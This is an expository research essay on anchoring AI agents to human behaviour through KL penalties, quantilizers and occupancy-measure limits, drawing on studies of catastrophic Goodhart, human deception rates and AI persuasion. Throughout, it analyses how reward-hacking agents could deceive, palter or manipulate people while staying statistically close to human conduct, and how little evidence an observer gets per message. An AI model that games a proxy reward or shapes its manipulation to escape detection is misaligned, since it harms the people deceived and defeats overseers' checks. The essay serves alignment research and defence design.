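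### When payoffs have a heavy tail

So far the prize has had a fixed size, so a small enough budget would control the agent. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some rewards no budget is small enough to do this.

The result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, whose chance of exceeding a large value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose the rewards people earn exceed x with probability 1/x², for x of 1 or more. The average reward is then 2, but one episode in 10,000 brings more than 100, and one in 100 million brings more than 10,000.

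A policy can exploit this by raising the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some number c. It multiplies the probability of every outcome above the threshold by one factor and reduces the probability of every outcome below it by another. The average reward rises by about c or more, since outcomes worth at least t now occur with probability c/t. The divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the human probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises, however large c is. The divergence doesn't vanish with an exponential tail, because the logarithm then grows in proportion to t.

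For the 1/x² rewards, raising the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | People exceed it | Agent exceeds it | Agent's average reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 202 | 0.0017 |

In the last row, the agent earns about 100 times the human average while behaving like a person in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000.

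These gains are in the proxy reward, which Kwa and colleagues treat as the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, the proxy can grow without limit even as the divergence shrinks to zero, while the true value falls back to the anchor's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

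An earlier post on the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, originally said it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the anchor by watching its behavior. A reader objected that the extreme rewards would have to occur during training, where they would stand out as outliers. The post now says "difficult", though its author still worries about future training methods that are harder to observe. The objection is a good one for designers who check their reward logs. But a high reward for a successful deception may look like the reward for a good sale, so designers who find an outlier would still have to check how the agent earned it.

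### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues also prove a theorem that favors anchoring. If the reward is light-tailed, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain, and the gain goes to zero with the divergence. Mroueh (2024) gives an explicit bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. When rewards under the anchor have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the gain is at most √(2σ² · KL), where σ is the standard deviation for a true bell curve. One nat of divergence then allows a gain of at most 1.4σ, and a hundredth of a nat allows at most 0.14σ.

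Under a further theorem, true value rises without limit as the designers relax the KL penalty, provided that true value and error are independent and light-tailed and that true value has no upper limit. This is less reassuring for manipulation, where independence is unlikely. A lie that wins a sale has a large positive error because it harms the customer. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give a light-tailed example in which strong selection on the proxy brings no gain in true value.

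They then tested whether real reward models, which score a language model's answers, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random sequences of word fragments with two open reward models, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger of the two. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve in most of these tests, but the larger reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

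A search for unusually high-scoring text did not find an exploit that fit a small budget either. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so better exploits may exist, but the result is evidence that these reward models were not heavy-tailed in the way the theorem requires.

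*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 does bound the gain for many heavy-tailed rewards. The theorem doesn't cover power laws such as the 1/x² rewards in the table. Bounding the gain for those rewards requires an order above 2, and tails that fall more slowly require higher orders. The ratio cap bounds the gain for any positive reward with a finite human average, because the agent's average can be at most 1/q times as large.

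Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores that they made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. A stronger reward model, which played no part in the training, judged quality. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed, while at orders 2 to 10 they typically rose and leveled off. This fits the theory, but the researchers used the same penalty weight at every order. Since higher orders give larger divergences for the same two policies, some of the benefit may have come from a heavier penalty.

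### Is the payoff from influencing people heavy-tailed?

Whether a reward can have the unlimited tail in the theorem depends mostly on how the designers score the agent. A Diplomacy agent's score is its share of the points, which can't exceed 1, and a customer's star rating can't exceed five. Neither reward can have that tail, however much damage the agent does to earn it.

Financial returns, by contrast, are heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues note, and the earlier post predicts that heavy tails are much more likely when the reward comes from real-world outcomes. An agent that earns commissions, donations or followers by talking to people may well face a heavy-tailed reward. Most conversations change little, but occasionally one persuades somebody to hand over their savings or sign a large contract. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured payoffs of this kind, so this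 is only a plausible guess.

The argument against a KL budget doesn't depend on whether the reward is heavy-tailed. Even without a heavy tail, if a deception is worth three honest deals, a budget of 1 nat is enough for the rate of deception to rise to 7%. If the reward is heavy-tailed, designers can't solve the problem by shrinking the budget. If it is bounded, they eventually can, but they lose most of the improvement they wanted.

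They could also limit the reward itself. If no deal can score more than an ordinary honest one, the first row of the prize table applies, where the agent deceives in 0.07% of episodes. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback for a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its rewards were clipped. For an agent that negotiates with people, this drawback will often be worth accepting.

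### How much can a few bits select?

According to another argument, even the ratio cap is weak. A quantilizer that keeps the top 2⁻ⁿ of strategies would score as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. If so, quantilizing is no safer than letting a perfect optimizer send a short message.

If the base policy writes strategies as random bit strings, with shorter strings more likely, then any n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A quantilizer that keeps about that top fraction therefore keeps only strategies at least as good as the best n-bit one. Conversely, if strategies from the base policy are listed in a fixed pseudo-random order, about one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a strategy that good should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. An optimizer can specify its position with about n bits.

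The first half of the argument fails when people are the anchor. People don't produce random bits, so the probability that a person types a short, ingenious and harmful program can be far below 2⁻ⁿ, or even zero. The second half still holds, but it describes an optimizer choosing among about 2ⁿ samples of human conduct. The agent can use its n bits only to select from what people do, not to write anything at all.

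This power is modest for practical values of q. A 0.01-quantilizer has fewer than 7 bits, and selecting the ruinous deception from human behavior takes 13.3. With 20 bits, however, the agent in effect picks the best of a million human episodes, about 100 of which contain the deception. Even if an optimizer and a quantilizer score equally, they may not do equal harm. The optimizer chooses the same strategy every time, while a quantilizer with n bits spreads its choices over the whole top fraction and takes no act more than 2ⁿ times as often as people do.

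A KL budget limits the average divergence across episodes without capping it in any single episode. A budget of one nat allows an average of 1.4 bits per episode, but the agent that carries out the deception in 15.5% of episodes uses 10.6 bits of selection in each of those.

### Acts that people never take

The best defense of KL is that any finite budget still rules out acts the anchor never performs. Some other measures of closeness don't, such as total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.155 on that distance, an agent could carry out the deception in 15.5% of episodes even if no person had ever done so.

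Cohen and colleagues also prove that when an agent maximizes reward under a total variation limit, the only actions it takes more often than the anchor are those that maximize the reward. This holds even if the anchor imitates trustworthy people perfectly. When the reward is faulty, the agent therefore uses all of its permitted deviation from the anchor for the behavior the designers fear. Cohen and colleagues consider KL safer because outcomes that are impossible under the anchor stay impossible for the agent.

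They also write that KL regularization keeps very unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely. This holds only for small budgets, since a KL budget of 1 nat can raise the probability of an act from 0.01% to 15.5%. KL regularization therefore protects much more strongly against impossible acts than against rare ones, and most manipulation is possible, even if rare.

The protection also holds only if the imitation model gives the act a probability of exactly zero, and neural networks that generate text do not normally give anything a probability of zero. Suppose the model gives an act a probability of one in 10⁴⁰, far too low to show up in testing. A budget of 1 nat would still let the agent do it in about 1.2% of episodes.

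Designers can give improbable acts a probability of exactly zero by removing them from the anchor, as piKL does with its shortlist. This is practical for moves in a board game but harder for conversation, because almost any particular 200-word message is extremely improbable, however ordinary it is. Removing every improbable message would leave the agent with almost nothing to say. Designers would instead have to remove improbable kinds of message, which requires deciding which differences between messages matter, a judgment that anchoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

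## The case that human-like manipulation passes through the anchor

Removing rare acts from the anchor would not prevent common manipulation. People flatter customers, leave out awkward facts, invent deadlines and make each other feel guilty. A model that learns to predict what people say learns these habits too, and an agent that picks the best-scoring human conduct will use them wherever they score well.

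Suppose 5% of the messages people send in some setting are deceptive, and every deceptive message scores higher than every honest one. A 0.05-quantilizer keeps the top 5% of human messages, which are the deceptive ones, so it deceives every time. It stays within its cap of 20, because each deceptive message is exactly 20 times as likely as it is among people. The divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats per message, and the agent writes only messages that a person could have written.

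An agent under milder selection deceives less often. A 0.25-quantilizer deceives in 20% of its messages, while an agent with a KL budget of 1 nat per message can deceive in up to 56%. Once every message is deceptive, stronger selection makes the deceptions more skillful. A 0.01-quantilizer uses only the best-scoring fifth of human deceptions, and if their scores follow a bell curve, that fifth averages 1.4 standard deviations above the average deception.

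The example assumes that deception scores best, and often it won't. A sales agent whose score drops with refunds and complaints may do better by being honest. If deceptive and honest messages score equally well, the quantilizer deceives 5% of the time, as people do.

### How often people deceive

Measured rates of deception range from under 2% to over 70% across settings, partly because studies count different things. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published twelve games of Diplomacy in which players had marked whether each message contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations, used a sample of 1,000 of these messages, which contained 80 lies (8%). Of 344 messages that experts had annotated for the deals under negotiation, 59 (17%) were lies. The narrower category that the paper calls deceptive moves makes up under 1.7% of all the messages,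 less than a tenth of the rate of lies in the annotated set.

Studies of negotiation usually count negotiations or people instead of messages. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister list three earlier results in *Predicting Competitive Unethical Negotiating Behaviour and Its Consequences*. Participants in one laboratory study misrepresented information in 28% of their negotiations. In another study, 34% of experienced negotiators both lied and left a false assumption uncorrected in negotiations that ended in agreement. In the third, *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* by Boles, Croson and Murnighan, people were deceptive about 13% of the time. Deception was more common when the other side would never learn the truth, and the people making the offers deceived most when they stood to gain most.

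Human manipulation includes more than lies. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 21% said they told outright lies in some or most of their negotiations, 52% said they paltered and 57% said they let a mistaken belief stand. Most of those who paltered did so to get a better deal.

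In daily life, deception is less frequent and mostly trivial. *Prevalence of Lying in America* (Serota, 2010) cites estimates of 0.59 to 1.96 lies per person per day, with the highest rates on the phone and the lowest by e-mail. UW-La Crosse's *How often do people lie* describes a later study in which 632 people reported 116,366 lies over 91 days. They averaged two lies a day, but about three-quarters of them told zero to two, and a few prolific liars told most of the rest. Lies made up about 7% of what people communicated, and almost nine in ten were white lies, such as pretending to like a gift. So serious lies were under 1% of communication, and even a cap of 20 times that rate would hold them to about 14%.

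Prolific liars are a problem for any anchor built from everyone's records. If one person in 20 lies constantly, an agent that imitates only those people diverges from the population by at most ln 20, or about 3 nats, over an entire relationship, however many messages it sends.

Laboratory tests of honesty give much higher rates. In a typical test, participants toss a coin in private and earn money if they report heads. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* covers 565 studies with 44,050 participants, in which 42% of men and 38% of women lied. The rate varied with the task and the temptation. Data Colada, a blog that scrutinizes behavioral research, objects that even the coin-toss studies differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

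That objection matters less for an anchored agent, because an imitation model predicts behavior situation by situation, so the relevant rate is the one for the situation at hand. In an experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problem or lie, and 55% lied. Others could either admit the problem or say, truthfully, that the car had started without trouble the week before in freezing weather, and 71% gave that misleading answer.

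Even with a cap of 1.4, an agent anchored to the second group could mislead every buyer, at a divergence of 0.34 nats. The same cap would limit a behavior with a 5% human rate to at most 7%. The sellers in this experiment were imaginary and had only two replies to choose from, so real rates may well be lower. Still, people deceive most when they have something to gain and little chance of being caught, and an anchor protects least in those situations.

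### Why the same act can do more harm

An agent can deceive at a human rate, using human tricks, and still do far more damage than a person. One reason is that it can choose among many drafts, while a person usually sends the first or second thing that comes to mind. If 5% of the messages drawn from the anchor are deceptive, an agent that draws 20 and sends the best one has a 64% chance of having at least one deceptive draft to choose from. With 100 drafts, it will have about five.

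An agent may also be better than people at choosing the right trick for each listener. Suppose people have ten tricks, use each in 0.5% of their messages, and any given listener falls for only one. A person who can't tell which one will work chooses correctly a tenth of the time. An agent that can tell could deceive at the human rate of 5% and choose correctly every time. Its deceptions would succeed ten times as often, at a divergence of only 0.12 nats per message. A limit on how often the agent deceives would not prevent this.

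Anchoring also limits only the rate of deception, not the total number of people deceived. A salesperson who sends 50 messages a day and deceives in 5% of them misleads two or three people. An agent that sends a million messages at the same rate misleads 50,000. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the shortage of human workers has until now limited scams and influence campaigns. They add that an agent's reach is also limited, because platforms check who can join and people have only so much attention.

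### AI against human persuaders

Early experiments found little difference in persuasive skill between AI and people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference close to zero. But their search ended in May 2025, and nine of their twelve comparisons involved versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

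Newer models are clearly better than people at persuasion, at least in text. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

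| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without restrictions | about 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

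The row for AI at human length and speed is the most relevant to anchoring. Unrestricted models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Holding the models to the debaters' length and speed cut the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An agent anchored to human chat records would also write short messages, since people rarely type 294 words into a chat. This is a point in favor of anchoring. But an AI at human length and speed still moved opinion about twice as far as an ordinary person did, and an anchor on the words alone would not slow its replies.

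Most of this was persuasion by argument, which is not in itself manipulation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested deception directly. Hölbling and colleagues included an earlier version of this study among the seven they pooled. Participants earned money for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a partner who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human partners earned money when the participant followed their advice.

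Participants got 70.2% of the questions right when working alone, 62.4% when a human partner argued for the wrong answer, and 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Claude's deception therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as the human partner's. Claude also helped more when both argued for the right answer, though the difference was smaller. An agent with this ability could deceive only as often as humans do and still mislead more people.

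Neither experiment shows how well people can tell an AI partner from a human one. Liu and colleagues told participants that their partner might be either. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants this or ask them to guess, but had them rate how human-like their partner seemed. AI limited to human length and speed was rated 7.5 points more human-like than unrestricted AI, so these limits probably make an AI harder to recognize. Recognizing it might not help much anyway, because labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, according to Hackenburg and colleagues.

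### What an observer could notice

KL divergence also measures how much evidence an observer gets, on average, from each message when trying to tell whether a person or the agent is writing. If the observer knows both policies, the best method is to add up the log-ratios of the messages. When the agent is writing, the total rises by the KL divergence per message on average. Starting from even odds, the observer reaches odds of 100 to 1 that the agent is writing when the total reaches ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

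Consider an agent that deceives in 10% of its messages instead of the human 5% and otherwise writes just as people do. Its divergence is 0.02 nats per message, so the observer needs roughly 220 messages. By then the agent has deceived about 22 times, and a person would have done so about 11 times. The number of messages falls quickly as the agent deceives more:

| Agent's deception rate | Divergence per message (nats) | Messages needed for odds of 100 to 1 |
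|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.001 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 220 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 33 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 2 |

These figures assume that the observer recognizes every deception. An observer who catches half of them, and wrongly flags one honest message in ten, would flag 12% of a person's messages and 14% of the agent's, and would need about 2,500 messages to tell the two apart. An observer who can't recognize deception at all couldn't distinguish them by counting deceptions.

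The people who receive the messages seem to be close to that position. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A customer also sees only a few messages. Even if the customer could label each one perfectly, six messages from the agent that deceives 10% of the time would move the odds from even to about 1.13 to 1.

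A company that runs the agent is much better placed, because the scale that makes the agent dangerous also lets the company collect 220 messages in minutes. Labeling those messages is the hard part. With access to both policies, the company could calculate the log-ratios without labels, but clearer explanations or better jokes would raise the total just as deception does. To learn whether the agent is deceiving people, someone has to check what it said against the facts.

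A smaller divergence budget therefore allows less extra deception but also makes it harder to find. At zero divergence, the agent deceives exactly as often as people do, and nothing in its messages distinguishes it from a person. Anchoring disguises manipulation in this sense, but it best hides the manipulation that adds least to the human rate. The exception is an agent whose tricks work better than people's, because it can do extra harm without deceiving more often.

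### Defenses and norms

People have a lifetime of practice with human tricks, which might protect them from an agent that uses only those tricks. Liu and colleagues' experiment offers some support. Over the ten questions, participants became steadily less likely to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer. After seeing through one of its wrong arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. With human partners, the same experience hardly changed the rate (60.0% against 59.1%). So people learned to trust the AI less, but they still trusted it about as much as a person.

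This defense may be weaker against an anchored agent. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' repetitive style may have helped participants resist them, and an agent that writes like a person would presumably repeat itself less.

Asking a direct question is another familiar defense. It works well against omissions, but *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) found that it may increase outright lies. Rogers and colleagues describe that study's simulated sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which no seller disclosed the fault unless the buyer asked.

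Persuasion also weakens over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about opinions, but it wouldn't help someone who had signed a contract before the effect faded.

Social norms punish deception, but the base rate already includes their effect. If 5% of people's messages are deceptive, that is the rate after people have taken guilt and reputation into account, and a quantilizer then multiplies it. Norms would restrain the agent further only if breaking them lowered its score.

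Punishment also depends on exposure. Boles and colleagues found that people rejected offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from truthful partners, but exposure had little effect on the liars' later behavior.

Much human restraint comes from conscience instead, and a score based on sales leaves that out. In the used-car experiment, the outright lie had an 80% chance of making the sale and the misleading truth only 60%, but more people were willing to use the misleading truth. They considered it more ethical. An agent that ranks replies by their chance of making the sale would rank the lie higher.

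### An anchor built from honest conduct

Designers can also try to remove deception from the anchor, as Cicero's designers did by training its dialogue on truthful messages. Such filtering helps more alongside a ratio cap than alongside a KL budget, but it is a poor substitute for the cap. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the deceptive messages, lowering their share from 5% to about 0.5%. Under a 20-fold cap, the maximum share of the agent's messages that can be deceptive falls from 100% to 10%. Under a KL budget of 1 nat per message, it falls only from 56% to 31%.

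A filter is also unlikely to remove deceptions at random. One that checks statements against the facts will miss paltering (misleading people with true statements), which the executives in Rogers and colleagues' survey used far more than lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, notes that some top Diplomacy players deceive without ever saying anything untrue. Suppose the 5% of deceptive messages is made up of 2% false statements and 3% misleading truths. A perfect filter for false statements leaves a base rate of about 3%, and a 20-fold cap then allows the agent to mislead people in 61% of its messages. The agent would lose little by switching to paltering, since negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied.

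Asking people to label their own deceptions would not solve this. Nearly a third of the executives considered their paltering honest, so they would presumably have labeled it honest. People can also flatter or guilt-trip someone without saying anything false. Designers who use a filter still have to define manipulation and decide, for instance, whether to keep white lies, which make up most everyday deception. Keeping them gives the agent practice in telling people what they want to hear, though removing them might make it tactless.

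Choosing whose conduct to copy may be easier than judging every message. Most people in the 91-day study told few lies, and bargainers deceived less when the other side would eventually learn the truth. Designers could collect records from such people and settings, such as advisers whose clients later see the full accounts. This requires far less labeling, and it reduces both lies and paltering if those people avoid both.

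Records of honest conduct are most useful when the person had a reason to deceive. A seller with a perfect car doesn't show what an honest seller says when the car has a fault. Without examples of honest sellers with faulty cars, the model has to extrapolate, and it may imitate sellers in general. In the used-car experiment, 29% of the sellers who could have misled the buyer with a true statement disclosed the breakdowns instead. An anchor needs many records of people like them, but ordinary sales records seldom show which sellers had something to hide.

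## Whether closeness is measured per message, per conversation or by its effect on people

The quantilizer's guarantee covers whatever its designers count as one action. If a whole conversation is one action, no conversation can become more than 1/q times as likely as it is among people. If each message is a separate action, the guarantee holds for every message, but the conversation as a whole can diverge much further from human behavior. Part of the disagreement over anchoring comes from this choice. The reassuring calculations usually limit divergence over a whole episode, while an agent such as piKL is penalized for divergence at each turn.

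### How small allowances add up

Suppose each message can be at most twice as likely as it is under the anchor. These ratios multiply, so a conversation in which the agent sends 20 messages can be up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it is under the anchor.

Divergences add up across messages, so 0.05 nats per message becomes 10 nats after 200 messages, which is enough to make a one-in-22,000 act certain. The other person's replies add nothing to this total if that person would answer a given message the same way whoever sent it, because the probabilities of the replies then cancel out.

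### When the harm is in the pattern

Taylor illustrated the problem with two simple games. In each, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and people name numbers at random. If an agent with q set to one eighth quantilizes each game separately, it always names numbers above 0.875. People name numbers that high in both games only once in 64 pairs. If all the harm comes from such pairs, the agent does 64 times as much harm as people.

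The agent can instead quantilize the pair, choosing at random from the top eighth of pairs by total score, which are those that total at least 1.5. In one eighth of these pairs, both numbers are above 0.875. The agent then does only 8 times as much harm as people, as guaranteed. It also scores a little lower, averaging about 1.67 per pair instead of 1.88.

Quantilizing each decision separately is safe enough if each decision does its own harm and the harms add up, because the total then stays within 8 times the human level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions on essentially this assumption, treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step, and gives an efficient way to calculate the resulting policy. The assumption is reasonable for insults, each of which hurts by itself, but not for messages that do harm only in combination.

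Taylor's example of such a failure is a stock-trading agent that buys or sells one share every minute. People do each half the time, so the agent can't make either choice more than twice as likely as it is among people. But another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million of them it runs the file as a program. The agent could trade in a sequence that spells out the code of a hostile AI. No single trade does any harm, so if harms simply added up, the agent would be at most twice as dangerous as people. Taylor thought that quantilizing each choice separately would usually be safe in practice, and asked for a condition that would allow it while ruling out cases like this.

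Such patterns can arise in ordinary conversation. Suppose an adviser is selling an investment fund and can mention either a success or a risk in each message. Everything the adviser says is true, and human advisers choose each half the time. Under a cap of 2 per message, an agent can be up to twice as likely as a human to choose either one, so it can mention a success every time. After 20 messages the client has heard no risks, though each message is one that an ordinary adviser might send.

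With a limit of 0.05 nats per message, the agent can mention successes about 66% of the time. Over 200 messages, that allows roughly 131 successes and 69 risks. If human advisers chose independently for each message, fewer than one in 100,000 would give an account this lopsided.

Real advisers do not make a new choice each time, and a few who are habitually one-sided raise the base rate, just as a few prolific liars raise the average rate of lying. If one adviser in 100 talks only about successes, a cap of 100 on the whole conversation would let the agent be one-sided with every client. So capping whole conversations protects people from patterns that hardly anyone follows, but much less from patterns that a few people follow all the time.

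Two studies of chatbots suggest that selective truth can do damage. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a naïve user and a chatbot that states only facts, but picks the fact that most supports what the user already thinks. The user was less likely to spiral into a delusion with this chatbot than with one that could invent facts. But the risk still rose with sycophancy, and the increase was already significant at a sycophancy setting of 0.1.

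*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots in real conversations gave a reflective summary of what the user had said in 36.3% of their messages, as any sympathetic listener does. They often then extended the user's idea and called it important, and 37.5% of their messages ascribed grand significance to the user. An anchor to human behavior would probably limit the grand claims, since few people talk like that, but not the summaries. The logs come from conversations that had gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary summaries lead to trouble.

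### What a limit on whole conversations costs

A cap on the whole conversation leaves an agent little room to be better than people. Suppose the quality of people's messages follows a bell curve, each message is independent, and the agent's score is the total quality of 20 messages. The table shows how much the best policy under each cap improves the average message.

| Cap on probability ratios | Improvement per message (standard deviations) | Largest possible ratio for a conversation |
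|---|---|---|
| 2 per conversation | 0.18 | 2 |
| 100 per conversation | 0.60 | 100 |
| 2 per message, applied separately | 0.80 | 1 million |
| 1 million per conversation | 1.1 | 1 million |
| 100 per message, applied separately | 2.7 | 10⁴⁰ |

The longer a conversation runs, the less improvement per message a cap on the whole conversation allows. Over 200 messages, a cap of 100 allows only 0.19 standard deviations per message. If one cap covered a year of daily conversations with the same person, the assistant would end up hardly better than an imitation of a person. Its designers could renew the cap for each conversation, but then the ratios would multiply across conversations as they did across messages.

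The table also gives a reason to measure closeness per conversation rather than per message. For the same worst case of a million, a cap on the conversation allows an improvement of 1.1 standard deviations, while a cap on each message allows 0.8, because an agent under the conversation cap can make up for a dull message with an excellent one.

Such a cap is simple to enforce once there is an imitation model. The system keeps a running product of the ratios and tightens the limit on the next message as the product approaches the cap. Once the budget is used up, the agent can only imitate. This may happen early in a conversation, since Cohen and colleagues' teaching agents used most of their budget in the first few replies.

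### Comparing situations instead of actions

Designers can also limit where the agent's actions lead. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan develop this idea in *Correlated Proxies*, using the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(situation s and action a at step t)

The sum is over all steps t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure add up to 1.

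One of their experiments simulates diabetes patients. An agent chooses insulin doses, and its proxy reward puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Each dose is close to what the base policy would give, but the shortfalls add up, and the patient ends up in a very different state than under the base policy, with blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

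Their main theorem assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations and actions of the base policy. It also assumes that the agent never does anything the base policy never does. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward. The χ² term is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If r is 0.8, the divergence is 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is instead 0.3, the bound is negative, and the agent may have done harm.

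The theorem does not guarantee that an agent can improve. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so maximizing the bound would just return the base policy.

They also prove that no such guarantee is possible for almost any penalty on the average difference in actions. In their proof, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving permanently from a good situation to a bad one, which the proxy rewards. The agent doubles that chance. Doubling a 1% chance makes the agent differ from the base policy by 0.004 nats per step in the good situation, and doubling a 0.1% chance makes it differ by 0.0004 nats. In both cases the agent's discounted time in the bad situation rises by about a third. A listener could lose their doubts in the same way if each message had a small chance of ending them for good.

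However, this proof is about averages. The total divergence over the sequence does not vanish as the steps get smaller, so limiting it still gives some protection. A limit on the divergence between whole conversations also limits the divergence between occupancy measures, because a conversation determines which situations the agent went through. Comparing only the situations can leave more room for harmless changes. For example, a clearer explanation that leaves the listener in the same situation as an ordinary one would still count toward a limit on divergence between conversations, but not toward a limit based only on the situations reached.

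The experiments compare both kinds of penalty with a base policy suited to each task, such as a standard model of human driving. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and its proxy reward leaves out the political cost. The table gives the true reward, and figures closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
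|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward without an anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Even the penalty on actions prevented disaster in all three tasks, but it produced no real improvement over the base policy in the glucose and pandemic tasks. The occupancy penalty came close to the best achievable result for glucose. In the traffic task, the difference between the two penalties was small. The occupancy penalty helped most where small changes accumulate from one step to the next, as they also do in a person's beliefs.

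These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight for each method. Choosing that weight required the true reward, which a real designer would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and propose a stricter method, which trains the agent against the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a better bound from the same information, raising the guaranteed gain in the example with r at 0.8 from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. Their agents had better worst-case results than the earlier method's and were competitive on the true reward, but designers still have to guess r.

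Nobody can calculate the divergence between occupancy measures directly in a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish situations the agent reaches from those the base policy reaches. The more confidently this network classifies a situation as the agent's, the larger the penalty. Liu and colleagues' most important finding for manipulation is that agents trained this way still entered situations the base policy never reached, because the second network had too little training. Training it more reduced the problem.

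They found no such situations in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they add that the network may have missed rare ones. They also prove that its error shrinks at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of samples, a rate at which halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The penalty matters most in situations like a client being about to hand over their life savings, but it would be least reliable there because such situations are rare in most sales records.

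### Including the other person's mind

An occupancy measure covers only what the designers include in their description of the situation. They can include blood sugar, which a glucose monitor measures, but they have no comparable way to measure what a customer believes. If the description is the transcript so far, comparing situations means comparing transcripts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two kinds of KL divergence are identical for language models trained on single responses. They expect the two to differ once developers train models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

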